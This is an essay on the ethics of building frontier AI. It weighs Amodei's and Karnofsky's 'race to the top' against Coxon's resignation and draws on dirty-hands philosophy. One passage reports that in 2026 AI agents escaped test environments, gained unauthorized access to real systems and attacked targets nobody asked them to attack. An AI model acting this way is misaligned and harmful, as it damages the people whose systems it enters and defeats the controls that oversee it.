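1. Somebody will build powerful AI, even if a particular careful company refuses to.
2. How developers build it changes how dangerous it is.
3. A careful company at the frontier can show that safety and commercial success go together.
4. Job candidates, customers and the media then reward that company for its care, which presses its rivals to follow.

He concludes that a company like Anthropic can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. He calls this a race to the top, which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

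In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI is inevitable. Powerful AI takes little more than data and raw computing power, he wrote, so a company that refuses to build it delays it only slightly, because others will build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, because he saw no way to convince them to stop. This argument depends on how quickly others would build it, because an inevitable technology can still arrive two years later if a strong company stays out.

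Amodei's claim that how AI is built matters is easier to accept. A developer decides what safeguards to put on a model, how carefully to train it, how hard to look for signs of trouble inside it, and whether to release it. Amodei adds that carefully built AI may be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. People who think nobody yet knows how to control such systems will reject his stronger claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

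The argument favors building AI over campaigning because a company that builds carefully and still makes money shows other companies that they could do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "middle way" between refusing to build the technology, which would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless.

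Amodei's best example comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many of them joined because of some responsible practice, X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, other companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organize it.

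This mechanism is believable, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and it shows only that rivals took an interest in X, not that they adopted it. The mechanism also works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and a company that drops X to keep up with its rivals can no longer recruit with it. So the argument can't justify giving up too many careful practices to stay at the frontier, because rivals would then have none to copy.

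Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. He writes that a leading company pulls the others up more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks its record vindicates the strategy overall. He also says the company has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

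Because of this tension, the four premises could all be true and the conclusion false. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and the company's good example lowers it by three percentage points. If the company's presence also leaves everyone less time to prepare, and this adds four points, the chance rises to 21% and the company has done harm. The argument also needs the premise that the improvement in practices lowers the risk more than the extra speed raises it.

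In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well. Losing a year could therefore do as much harm. But he thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". On that view, Anthropic did little damage if it sped up AI development in its early years, but speeding it up now does a great deal.

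### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky makes a gloomier case for the same choice. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. That July he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. He also warned that he is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a large financial stake in the company. He joined partly because nobody would have seen him as independent anywhere else.

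Karnofsky thinks a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in ways that others cannot. It can invent safety measures that require so little sacrifice that rivals may well adopt them. People in the field call what a developer gives up to be safe the "safety tax", and Karnofsky thinks a company that makes good decisions can get a large benefit while giving up very little. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, make it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A frontier company can also try out policies that regulators might later require of everyone, and it can put pressure on rivals by recruiting as the responsible employer, as Amodei describes.

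The company can also publish how its models behave, both in tests and in ordinary use. This would help even if no rival copied anything, so it is the strongest part of Karnofsky's case. But it depends on the company publishing findings that could hurt its business. Outsiders could also do some of this work if developers gave them access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and a government could require a less careful company to do the same.

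Karnofsky's model for measures that are easy to adopt is Open Philanthropy's funding of campaigners who asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters would turn up, and the company would decide that the bad publicity wasn't worth it. He thinks companies have kept perhaps half of these pledges, maybe more, and he generally regards this as Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. The goal was to make the situation better, "not to make the situation good", and he is content with that goal in AI as well.

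The egg campaigns support Karnofsky's point that companies will make changes that cost them little. They are weaker support for joining the race, because campaigners won those pledges without first having to build a leading egg business. Karnofsky would probably not mind this objection much, since he believes that outside groups can do as much good as people at Anthropic.

Many people tell him that it is unethical to race, whatever good he does along the way. He agrees that racing would be wrong, as littering is, if everyone wanted to go slower and sped up only to keep pace with the others, because the world would then be better if everyone who thought like him held back. But he denies that AI development is like this, because too many of the people doing it don't believe in the dangers, or don't mind them, and they would not slow down just because he did. He imagines that if Anthropic dropped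 out, its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thinks the world would be worse off on balance.

In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it had dropped its promise to pause because of a collective action problem. That fits awkwardly with Karnofsky's statement seven months earlier that coordination explained "almost nothing" about the challenge of AI risk. On both accounts a company achieves little by stopping alone, but they differ over blame. If the other developers would gladly slow down together, then by Karnofsky's own standard a company that races is part of the problem, and it ought to work hard for an agreement. If they would not, only law can slow them. Karnofsky does think that getting the risk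 really low requires government rules that bind every developer.

### Choosing the lesser evil

Karnofsky wants AI development to slow down, but he works for a company in the race because he thinks staying out would be worse. Anthropic expressed similar reluctance in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*, writing that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and "not the ones we hope for". It also acknowledged that its work might bias its view of how AI would develop. Amodei is more optimistic and believes AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, so he sees building it carefully as a good thing to do as well as the less bad option.

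Kai Nielsen, the philosopher who called dirty hands a conceptual confusion, offers the moral theory that best suits this position. In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, Nielsen (2007) argues that politicians who take normally completely unacceptable measures to avoid something worse are not guilty of moral crimes, provided they choose the lesser evil. In his view, if every option leads to some evil or sustains one, the person who picks the least bad has done what he ought to do, and so has done no wrong.

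Stephen de Wijze disagrees with Nielsen, but his paper *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (2022) explains the reasoning behind this view. Before acting, a person weighs the reasons for and against the act, any of which can outweigh others, and reaches a verdict. To call the act right is just to report that verdict. There can be only one verdict on each act, so someone who says an act was both right and wrong has either given two contradictory verdicts or counted twice a reason against the act that had already been outweighed.

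Suppose a company breaks a promise to its employees because keeping it would let a reckless rival take the lead. The promise was a reason not to do this, perhaps a strong one. If the danger from the rival really did outweigh it, then on Nielsen's view the company did right, and an employee who complains that it wronged her is raising something the company has already taken into account. Nielsen would expect the managers to feel guilty, because they have done something that would be "horribly wrong" in normal circumstances. But on this view their hands are clean, and their guilt, like the unease of a passenger on a safe flight, does not show that they did anything wrong. They might still apologize or pay compensation, but only because that would do some good.

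Some people who reject the idea of guilt here still think there is something to regret. The Christian ethicist Nigel Biggar, whose position *‘Dirty Hands’* (2023) examines, thinks the "dirt" in dirty hands is really regret. A person can keep regretting what he had to do without having done wrong.

Amodei and Karnofsky can think that building AI is the best option without being consequentialists. Still, when Amodei looks back on six years of hard trade-offs, he speaks of mistakes. In Nielsen's view, a mistake is the only fault possible in someone who chooses carefully and in good faith. Karnofsky answers the charge that racing is unethical mostly by predicting what would happen if he stopped.

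People who hold this view might also appeal to Weber's ethic of responsibility, which supports them up to a point. Weber would have had little patience with someone who left the field to reckless people and then blamed them for the result.

But Nielsen asks for less than Weber did. In Nielsen's view, someone who has chosen the lesser evil has nothing more to answer for. Weber's politician still has to answer for the evil he chose, including what it did to his own character, even if he would choose it again. For Anthropic, answering for results would mean taking responsibility for its share of the acceleration, which Amodei begins to do by admitting that being ahead speeds up the field. It would also mean saying in advance what results would show that the strategy had failed. Amodei, who believes that people can build AI safely, offers one condition, writing that if Anthropic ever came to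 believe otherwise, "we would stop".

That is the wrong test, because his case for building depends on whether Anthropic lowers the total risk, and he should be willing to stop if it doesn't. He could go on believing that safe AI is possible while evidence piled up that Anthropic was making the race faster and no safer. Anthropic would also be the judge, with a great deal of money depending on the answer.

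### The missing brake

R. M. Hare thought guilt was useful because it makes people reluctant to break good rules. Someone who expects to feel guilty about breaking a rule will put it off until he has no choice, and will do it only to prevent something both imminent and almost certainly disastrous. An executive who has learned from Nielsen that a justified compromise is nothing to feel guilty about comes to the next one without that reluctance.

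Walzer objects that useful guilt tends to fade in anyone who accepts Hare's explanation of it. Walzer allows that some people might agree that they cannot be guilty but still feel guilty, out of a "superstitious anxiety", but he thinks this is less likely the more fully they accept the theory. He concludes that the utilitarian account is no use if the people in power believe it.

Walzer also objects that Hare is recommending that innocent people suffer for the general good, since guilt is a form of suffering and the people whose guilt Hare finds useful have done nothing wrong. If they really are innocent, Walzer argues, other people should help them get over their guilt.

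The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion of dirty hands with Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, whose Lady Carbury is a good example of someone without this restraint. She defends a financier who may ruin hundreds of people but might, she thinks, create a world in which millions are rich and happy. When a friend asks whether she would do evil to produce good, she replies, "I do not call it doing evil." The financier is a swindler. Nielsen could fairly say that a swindler is not choosing the lesser evil, but Lady Carbury sees no reason to look closely because the benefits she imagines are so large.

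One consequentialist reply is that Walzer has shown at most that it would be useful for powerful people to believe in their own guilt, and a useful belief can be false. Nielsen could therefore be right about guilt even if his view makes his readers a little too comfortable.

Guilt is also an unreliable restraint, because it stops only scrupulous people and can stop them from doing what they should. Nielsen complains that identifying the lesser evil and bringing oneself to choose it are hard enough without philosophers adding a dilemma of their own. The idea of dirty hands can also weaken the restraint. De Wijze, who defends the idea, reports his opponents' worry that talk of justified wrongdoing gives people moral cover, because anyone who wants to do something terrible can call it necessary and honourable.

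A consequentialist can also restrain himself by means other than feelings. If he knows that people under pressure make biased calculations, he has good reason to bind himself in advance with published rules, outside inspectors and laws that he can't change. He can accept these limits without believing that breaking a rule is wrong in itself, as long as he sees that someone in his position will be too quick to find exceptions.

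This is hard to fault in theory, but it is awkward for Anthropic, which had a rule of this kind in its promise to pause and withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company had repeatedly found its voluntary rules too rigid, drawing lines that seemed important beforehand but turned out to be silly. That may well be true of particular lines, but a company in a race can easily mistake an inconvenient line for a silly one, which is a good reason to give someone else the power to slow it down. Amodei now wants laws that would do so.

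### What has to be true

Since this view justifies building AI by its results, it depends on a number of factual claims:

- If the careful company left, its rivals would reach the same capabilities almost as soon.
- Developers know enough, or can learn enough in time, for careful building to lower the risk substantially.
- The safety measures that matter most are cheap. If they turn out to be expensive, a company can't adopt them and keep its place, and its rivals won't copy them.
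- Rivals copy the substance of good practices, including the parts that job candidates and journalists never see.
- Much of this work requires a company at the frontier, and campaigners, regulators and outside researchers could not do it as well.
- The good the company does outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.
- The company stays careful while it competes. Karnofsky was not sure a few years ago that any company could do both. In 2025 he thought Anthropic was managing it, though he added that "this may not last".

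## The view that no one should build it, whatever others do

Some critics could accept every item on that list and still think Anthropic should not build frontier AI. In their view, a company may not build something it believes could kill everyone, even when its rivals are about to build the same thing less carefully. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for roughly this reason.

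### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

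Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but stayed because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes this, along with Coxon's suggestion that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. A week later, answering questions on X, Coxon said that Anthropic's leaders were wrong to use consequentialist philosophy to justify pushing the frontier forward, and that people who think a race is inevitable should still stay out of it, according to 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

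Coxon gave up some money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares don't vest until they have stayed for six, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So he objected to the race itself rather than to a broken rule, and would presumably have objected even if Anthropic had kept all its promises.

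Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger kept his job and thought the company was doing what it could, but he admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw the exchange as a sign of a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seemed to believe in the danger and nobody believed they could stop alone.

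Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. They agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to 凤凰网科技, he also told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would make a disaster much more likely. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

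Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people should do. That is a little unfair, because Coxon had mentioned a ban. But his posts were too short to explain why a person should refuse to take part when refusing may not prevent anything. Philosophers and critics of the AI companies offer several reasons, some much better than others.

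### Risk without consent

The most direct reason for this view is that building advanced AI exposes billions of people to a risk of death they have not agreed to. If Hubinger's estimate of 10% is right, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million, out of a world population of about eight billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of dirty hands quotes a phrase for this kind of act from W. H. Auden's poem "Spain": "the deliberate increase in the chances of death".

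The problem has already occurred on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Amodei describes the OpenAI case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, as a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

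Taken literally, the consent argument would also rule out driving, airlines and power stations, since all of them impose a small risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. People put up with these risks because they are small, most people benefit from the activities, and the law sets limits and makes those who cause harm pay for it. Advanced AI fails to meet at least two of these conditions, because the risk is not small on Hubinger's estimate and nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction.

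Whether people would benefit is harder to settle. Someone dying of a disease that Amodei thinks AI could cure might accept a 10% risk that her healthy neighbour would not, and neither can choose for herself alone. The dying woman could also object that she never agreed to a delay either. Most people think that endangering someone needs her permission more than failing to rescue her does. Still, her complaint shows that giving everyone a veto cannot be the right rule.

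Anthropic has a better reply. Hubinger's figure covers AI from all developers, so if Anthropic's work lowers the total risk, it makes each person safer, and she has good reason to accept it. Surgeons reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree if she could. But they may guess at a patient's wishes only because they can't ask her. A surgeon who could ask but didn't, because he was confident she would agree, would be doing something wrong even if the operation went well. Governments have ways of asking the public.

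So the consent argument shows that a company can't rely on its own estimate that it is lowering the risk instead of asking the people who bear that risk. The argument doesn't rule out ever building advanced AI.

### One rule for every company

Critics also accuse the companies of making exceptions for themselves. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A company that would be horrified to see a rival build superintelligence has to explain why it may do so itself, and "they would have done it anyway" is not usually a good explanation. For example, a man who learns that two others are planning to kill his neighbour may not try to kill her first, even by a method that gives her a slightly better chance of surviving.

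The comparison is unfair in one way, since the killers want the neighbour dead and nobody at Anthropic wants that. A company can also hold, as a principle for everyone, that careful developers may build a dangerous technology if reckless ones will build it regardless. Anthropic does not contradict itself by building AI, because it does not condemn its rivals simply for doing the same. It thinks that they, like Anthropic itself, should build it more slowly and with better safeguards.

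The principle causes trouble in practice because each developer decides for itself who counts as careful. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI turned out. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and came to much the same conclusion about themselves. If everyone who distrusts the others follows this principle, several companies end up racing because each believes it is the responsible one. Kant's test is useful for identifying principles like this, which sound reasonable when one company adopts them but do great damage when all of them do.

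Amodei also distinguishes between governments, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many people would agree that such power is safer with democracies, and that is a real difference between the cases. But a Chinese developer who distrusts the United States can adopt the same principle with the countries swapped, and he will be no easier to dissuade.

Coxon thinks that believing a race is inevitable helps cause it. In his Q&A he said that Anthropic had largely started the latest contest, over AI systems that build their own successors, because it believed the contest was coming anyway. He also said that OpenAI had dropped Sora, its video generator, and other projects because Anthropic was competing so hard. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and Coxon offered little evidence about its motives. But the general worry is sound, because a company that is certain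 a race is coming can start one without blaming itself.

Coxon added that Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of the Chinese and American governments to believe in negotiations. This was at best half true of Amodei by then. His September essay had proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and in November he welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. If he thinks such agreements are possible, he can't also treat the race as a given when he justifies being in it.

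Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by saying what conduct it would accept from a rival it distrusts. If it would object to OpenAI training a system that OpenAI's own staff thought might kill everyone, even with the same safeguards and reasons as Anthropic, then Anthropic's principle depends on a belief in its own good character that outsiders have no reason to share.

### Williams's chemist

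Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of someone refusing a job that another person will do anyway. In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, he described George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that he wants George to take the job partly because it would otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research much more zealously.

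A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever someone else's plans make it costly, then other people's projects determine his actions, rather than his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the wholeness of his life more than his honesty.

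Coxon's position was close to George's. His job was to make models more capable, and Anthropic could hire someone more eager to do it. The older chemist's argument also closely resembles the reasoning that led careful people to found AI companies.

But the companies' version is weaker than his in one respect. He wants George in the job because George will work slowly, and a frontier company can't work slowly without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic has to pursue capabilities as zealously as the rival it fears and hope that its care about safety makes up for that. If George had promised to design better nerve gas than the other candidate in order to win influence over how the laboratory stored it, fewer readers would have been inclined to say he should take the job.

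Integrity has limits as an argument for refusal. Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams disliked how quickly utilitarians answer this, but he supposed they were probably right that Jim should shoot. He never claimed that a person's convictions outweigh any number of lives. If Coxon could have greatly reduced the chance of extinction by staying, Williams's argument would not obviously have required him to leave.

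Williams's argument from integrity also applies to people with other convictions. Amodei has believed since 2014 that AI could transform medicine, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Asking him to abandon that project because of what other developers might do with his results would require the same kind of sacrifice. So Williams's argument gives Coxon a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't give anyone else a duty to do the same. To show that nobody should build advanced AI, a critic needs an argument about what the builders do to other people.

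### Prohibitions that hold in an emergency

Absolutists could supply that argument if they held that building a machine that may kill everyone is always wrong. But this would prohibit an act because of its risk, and an absolute ban on risk would forbid nearly everything, since almost anything a person does has some tiny chance of killing someone.

An absolutist might therefore ban only risks above a certain size. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that such cutoffs lead to odd results. Suppose nobody may take a risk of extinction greater than 1%. A company trains a model with a 0.6% risk and later trains another with the same risk. The rule allows each one, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, which is forbidden. A company that releases a new model every few months could build up a large total risk without ever breaking the rule. The absolutist can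 reply that the rule should apply to the whole programme, which seems right, but then somebody has to add up the risks of a programme that has no planned end.

Some critics defend a firm line on practical grounds instead, because people under pressure calculate badly. Someone who keeps a rule only when the stakes are low isn't very reliable. This is a good argument for having rules, but it has to be weighed against other practical arguments. The rule against murder works well partly because almost everyone accepts it and the police enforce it. A rule against building superintelligence would protect the public far less if only worried people obeyed it. But no rule has ever become generally accepted without some people following it first.

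Threshold deontologists allow exceptions to moral rules when the stakes are high enough, and no stakes are higher than human extinction. An AI company could therefore argue that it may break almost any ordinary rule to stop a reckless rival from causing extinction. But the argument changes substantially because the company might cause that extinction itself.

In Walzer's torture case, the politician tortures one man to save hundreds, so the wrong is much smaller than the disaster it is meant to prevent. An AI company that builds to stop a rival from causing extinction risks causing extinction itself. Larger stakes therefore strengthen the case for building and the case against it equally, and the choice depends only on how likely the company and the rival each are to kill everyone.

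Even knowing the probabilities may not settle whether a careful company should build. In an invented example, the chance of extinction is 15% if the company stays out, all of it from rivals. If it builds, rivals copy some of its precautions and the risk from them falls to 8%, but the company's own systems add 4%, so the total is 12%.

| | Company stays out | Company builds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from rivals | 15% | 8% |
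| Risk from the company | 0% | 4% |
| Total | 15% | 12% |

A threshold deontologist who looks at the total saved will say the company should build. Cutting the risk by three percentage points saves, on average, 240 million of the world's eight billion people, far more than the hundreds in Walzer's case. But many people think a threshold should compare the harm someone does with the harm he prevents. The company removes seven points of risk by adding four, a ratio of less than two to one. Someone who would not kill one person to save two should hesitate over that trade, though imposing a risk is usually less bad than killing outright. People who accept every number in the table can therefore still disagree about whether the company has passed the threshold.

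Walzer's later writing on emergencies can also be used by both sides. He held that no government may "put the life of the community and all its members at risk" if it has an action available, even an immoral one, that would avoid or reduce the risk. An AI company could take this as permission to build, but an employee who thinks the company is the danger could take it as permission to leak its secrets or sabotage its training runs. Anyone drawn to the emergency argument should consider how many other people could use it to justify immoral acts.

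Two of the limits that Walzer placed on terrorists who claim to face an emergency would help here. He distrusted their claim to have no alternative, writing that last resort has "only a notional finality" and that they seldom try the other options first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not applying the same suspicion to governments, and it would be sensible to apply it to companies too. Walzer also thought that attacks on German civilians in the 1940s might have been excusable if they had been likely to stop the murder of the Jews, which they were not. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence matters a lot by this standard, because it means that Anthropic can claim to improve the odds but can't yet claim that it is likely to succeed.

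### Leaving the field to others

Karnofsky makes the obvious reply to all of this, which is that refusing to build AI leaves the work to people who don't fear the technology. Whether the harm would then happen anyway is a factual question that applies to much more than AI. Even a critic who thinks building is wrong should want to know the answer, because keeping to that principle would have at least a very serious downside if it made a catastrophe more likely.

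Defenders of political compromise say, more harshly, that a politician who wants clean hands "should have stayed at home". Walzer thought that an official who keeps his innocence in a crisis may fail in the duties of his office. The retort is a good answer to someone who seeks power and then refuses to use it, but not to Coxon, who left.

People like Coxon also get some support from Walzer, who thought most of us probably have a right to avoid positions that might require terrible acts. A citizen can use that right without explaining how the country will manage without him. The founders of an AI company had the same right and voluntarily gave it up. Somebody has to take a minister's job and face its choices, because a country needs a government, but nobody had to start Anthropic. Its founders therefore can't treat the hard choices of running it as something that happened to them, and they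 need a good reason for having taken on the job.

This right protects people who decline, but it doesn't oblige others to do the same, and the case for declining differs from job to job. Coxon made models more capable, while Hubinger studies how to make them safe. Hubinger could tell the public that Anthropic has no adequate plan partly because he still worked there. If the arguments for refusal are sound, they apply most strongly to jobs like Coxon's, and to Hubinger's only so far as his work helps the company to keep racing. Leaving also doesn't undo what someone has already contributed, and Coxon's three years of research presumably helped to build the systems he now warns about.

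Refusing can also be a political act, as it was for Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Coxon clearly meant his resignation to have an effect. paddo notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Senator Ted Cruz found the posts "scary as hell". It is harder to show that any of this changed what the companies did. Amodei's essay came out within days, but he published it alongside statements from other chief executives and may well have planned it before Coxon left.

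A whole company that refused to build AI would lose its influence over how its rivals build it, but people might take its warnings more seriously. Coxon felt he had to tell readers that talk of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", and Amodei writes that Anthropic gets accused of hype when it warns about AI's risks. It would be much harder to accuse a company of hype if it had closed a profitable business because it believed its own warnings.

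## The view that the compromise is justified and still wrong

Some people accept most of Coxon's objections and go to work for an AI company anyway. They could argue, as Karnofsky does, that they have chosen the best option available and have nothing to apologize for. On the more demanding dirty-hands view, a person or a company may help build dangerous AI if staying out would be worse, but they have to admit that they are wronging people, give something up for it, and work to end the situation that made it necessary.

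Executives rarely talk like this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came close in his November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. His new job was to help write the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have.

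He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic itself might well cause human extinction or play an important part in it. He wrote that everyone who chooses to work there should "face this fact directly". He believed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could find, and concluded that it amounted to getting lucky or hoping to "get the AIs to solve the problem for us". He did not think the medical and economic benefits justified the risk. He thought the only justification that could work was that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway, and added that people can misuse this one too, when they really just want to be part of the action.

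Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. A frontier company can publish alarming findings about its own models, set a good example and support regulation, and he guessed that Anthropic's work of this kind outweighed what it added to the race. He felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, but he warned that this exercise can mislead, because if the company didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else. He also denied that the company's overall effect settled whether he should join. Joining a harmful institution usually does harm, because an employee normally strengthens what it is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect.

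Carlsmith was wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good things that would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because dropping out of the race would be such a step. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wished he were more confident that it would do so.

His promises were mostly about his own conduct. He would need Anthropic's approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and he would regard losing his freedom to write about anything else as a strong reason to leave. He would try to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He did not think he had to defend the company or speak up every time he disagreed with it. If he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped "to simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". When readers objected that someone in his role should not own Anthropic shares, he said he would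 accept them for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, and might give them up later.

One reader complained that the essay read like a full justification for not taking the job, which is a fair description of about half of it. But Carlsmith never says that he is doing wrong by joining. He has a fairly strong intuition that safety researchers at these companies act rightly, by moral rules as well as by results. He condemns the situation, writing that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to proceed. A strict believer in dirty hands would object that if no company may impose such a risk, then someone who knowingly helps a company that does so seems to share in the wrong, even if his own work makes the risk a little smaller.

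### The moral remainder

Opponents of the dirty-hands view ask what someone who has done the right thing could still have to answer for. A 1978 example from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg helps answer this. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay the owner back. The owner still had rights over his property, even though the hiker had a better reason to use it.

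The hiker can pay cheerfully, and nobody expects him to feel guilty, but Walzer expects more of his politician. In a 2005 paper, Stephen de Wijze tried to describe what such a politician should feel, which he calls tragic remorse. He contrasts it with agent-regret, Bernard Williams's term for what a lorry driver feels when he has killed a child through no fault of his own. Ordinary remorse belongs to someone who did wrong and should have acted differently. A person with dirty hands knows that he wronged somebody and would have to do it again, and de Wijze thinks this deserves its own painful emotion. On his account, part of the pain comes from having been drawn into other people's immoral projects, which left no way to avoid doing wrong.

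AI companies blame their rivals for leaving them no option that avoids wrongdoing. That excuse is weaker for a company that helped start the race. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers even remorse inconclusive evidence that someone has dirty hands. Carlsmith wrote that part of him felt "heavier" about starting work, and that "This is not a game humanity is ready to play." That sounds more like dread than remorse, which makes sense because the harm he fears has not happened.

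### Whether anyone should be punished

Outsiders can't inspect a person's feelings, which is one reason Walzer wanted a definite penalty. The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels think this would be unjust. Blame makes sense only if a person was free to do otherwise, and someone with dirty hands supposedly did what he had to do, and was right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the public wanted the deed done and enjoyed the results, it would be hypocritical to disgrace the one person who did it. Walzer partly agreed, writing that people cannot punish such a politician without dirtying their own hands, and must then find some way to penalize themselves. Coady replies that this never ends, because penalizing themselves would then call for a further penalty.

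These objections are much weaker when the actor is an AI company. Its leaders chose to enter the race and could leave it, so they had to weaken a promise only if they wanted to keep up. The public didn't ask them to do it, either.

A penalty can also be useful without expressing blame. Suppose a company's executives agreed in advance to forfeit a large part of their shares if they ever broke a safety commitment. They would then break one only if they thought it necessary, and outsiders would have some reason to believe that it was. This is close to the hiker's bill for the furniture. The penalty would have to be large enough to hurt, but not so large that it stopped executives from breaking a commitment in a real emergency.

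### Whether a company can be guilty

Walzer's politician is a single person with a conscience, whereas a company's decisions are spread over many people who come and go. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be responsible in its own right if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Frontier AI companies clearly meet these conditions. Anthropic even publishes its judgement of whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

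List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue that this responsibility belongs to the company as well as to its staff. In an invented example, a board of three agrees to drop a safety promise only if a rival is about to take the lead and would be dangerous if it did.

| | Is a rival about to lead? | Would that be dangerous? | Should we drop the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
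| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the first two questions and act on the answers, the company drops the promise even though two of the three think it shouldn't. An employee who relied on the promise has a complaint, but she can't direct all of it at B and C, because they opposed the result, or at A, because A had only one vote. If she may blame only individuals, some of the responsibility is assigned to no one.

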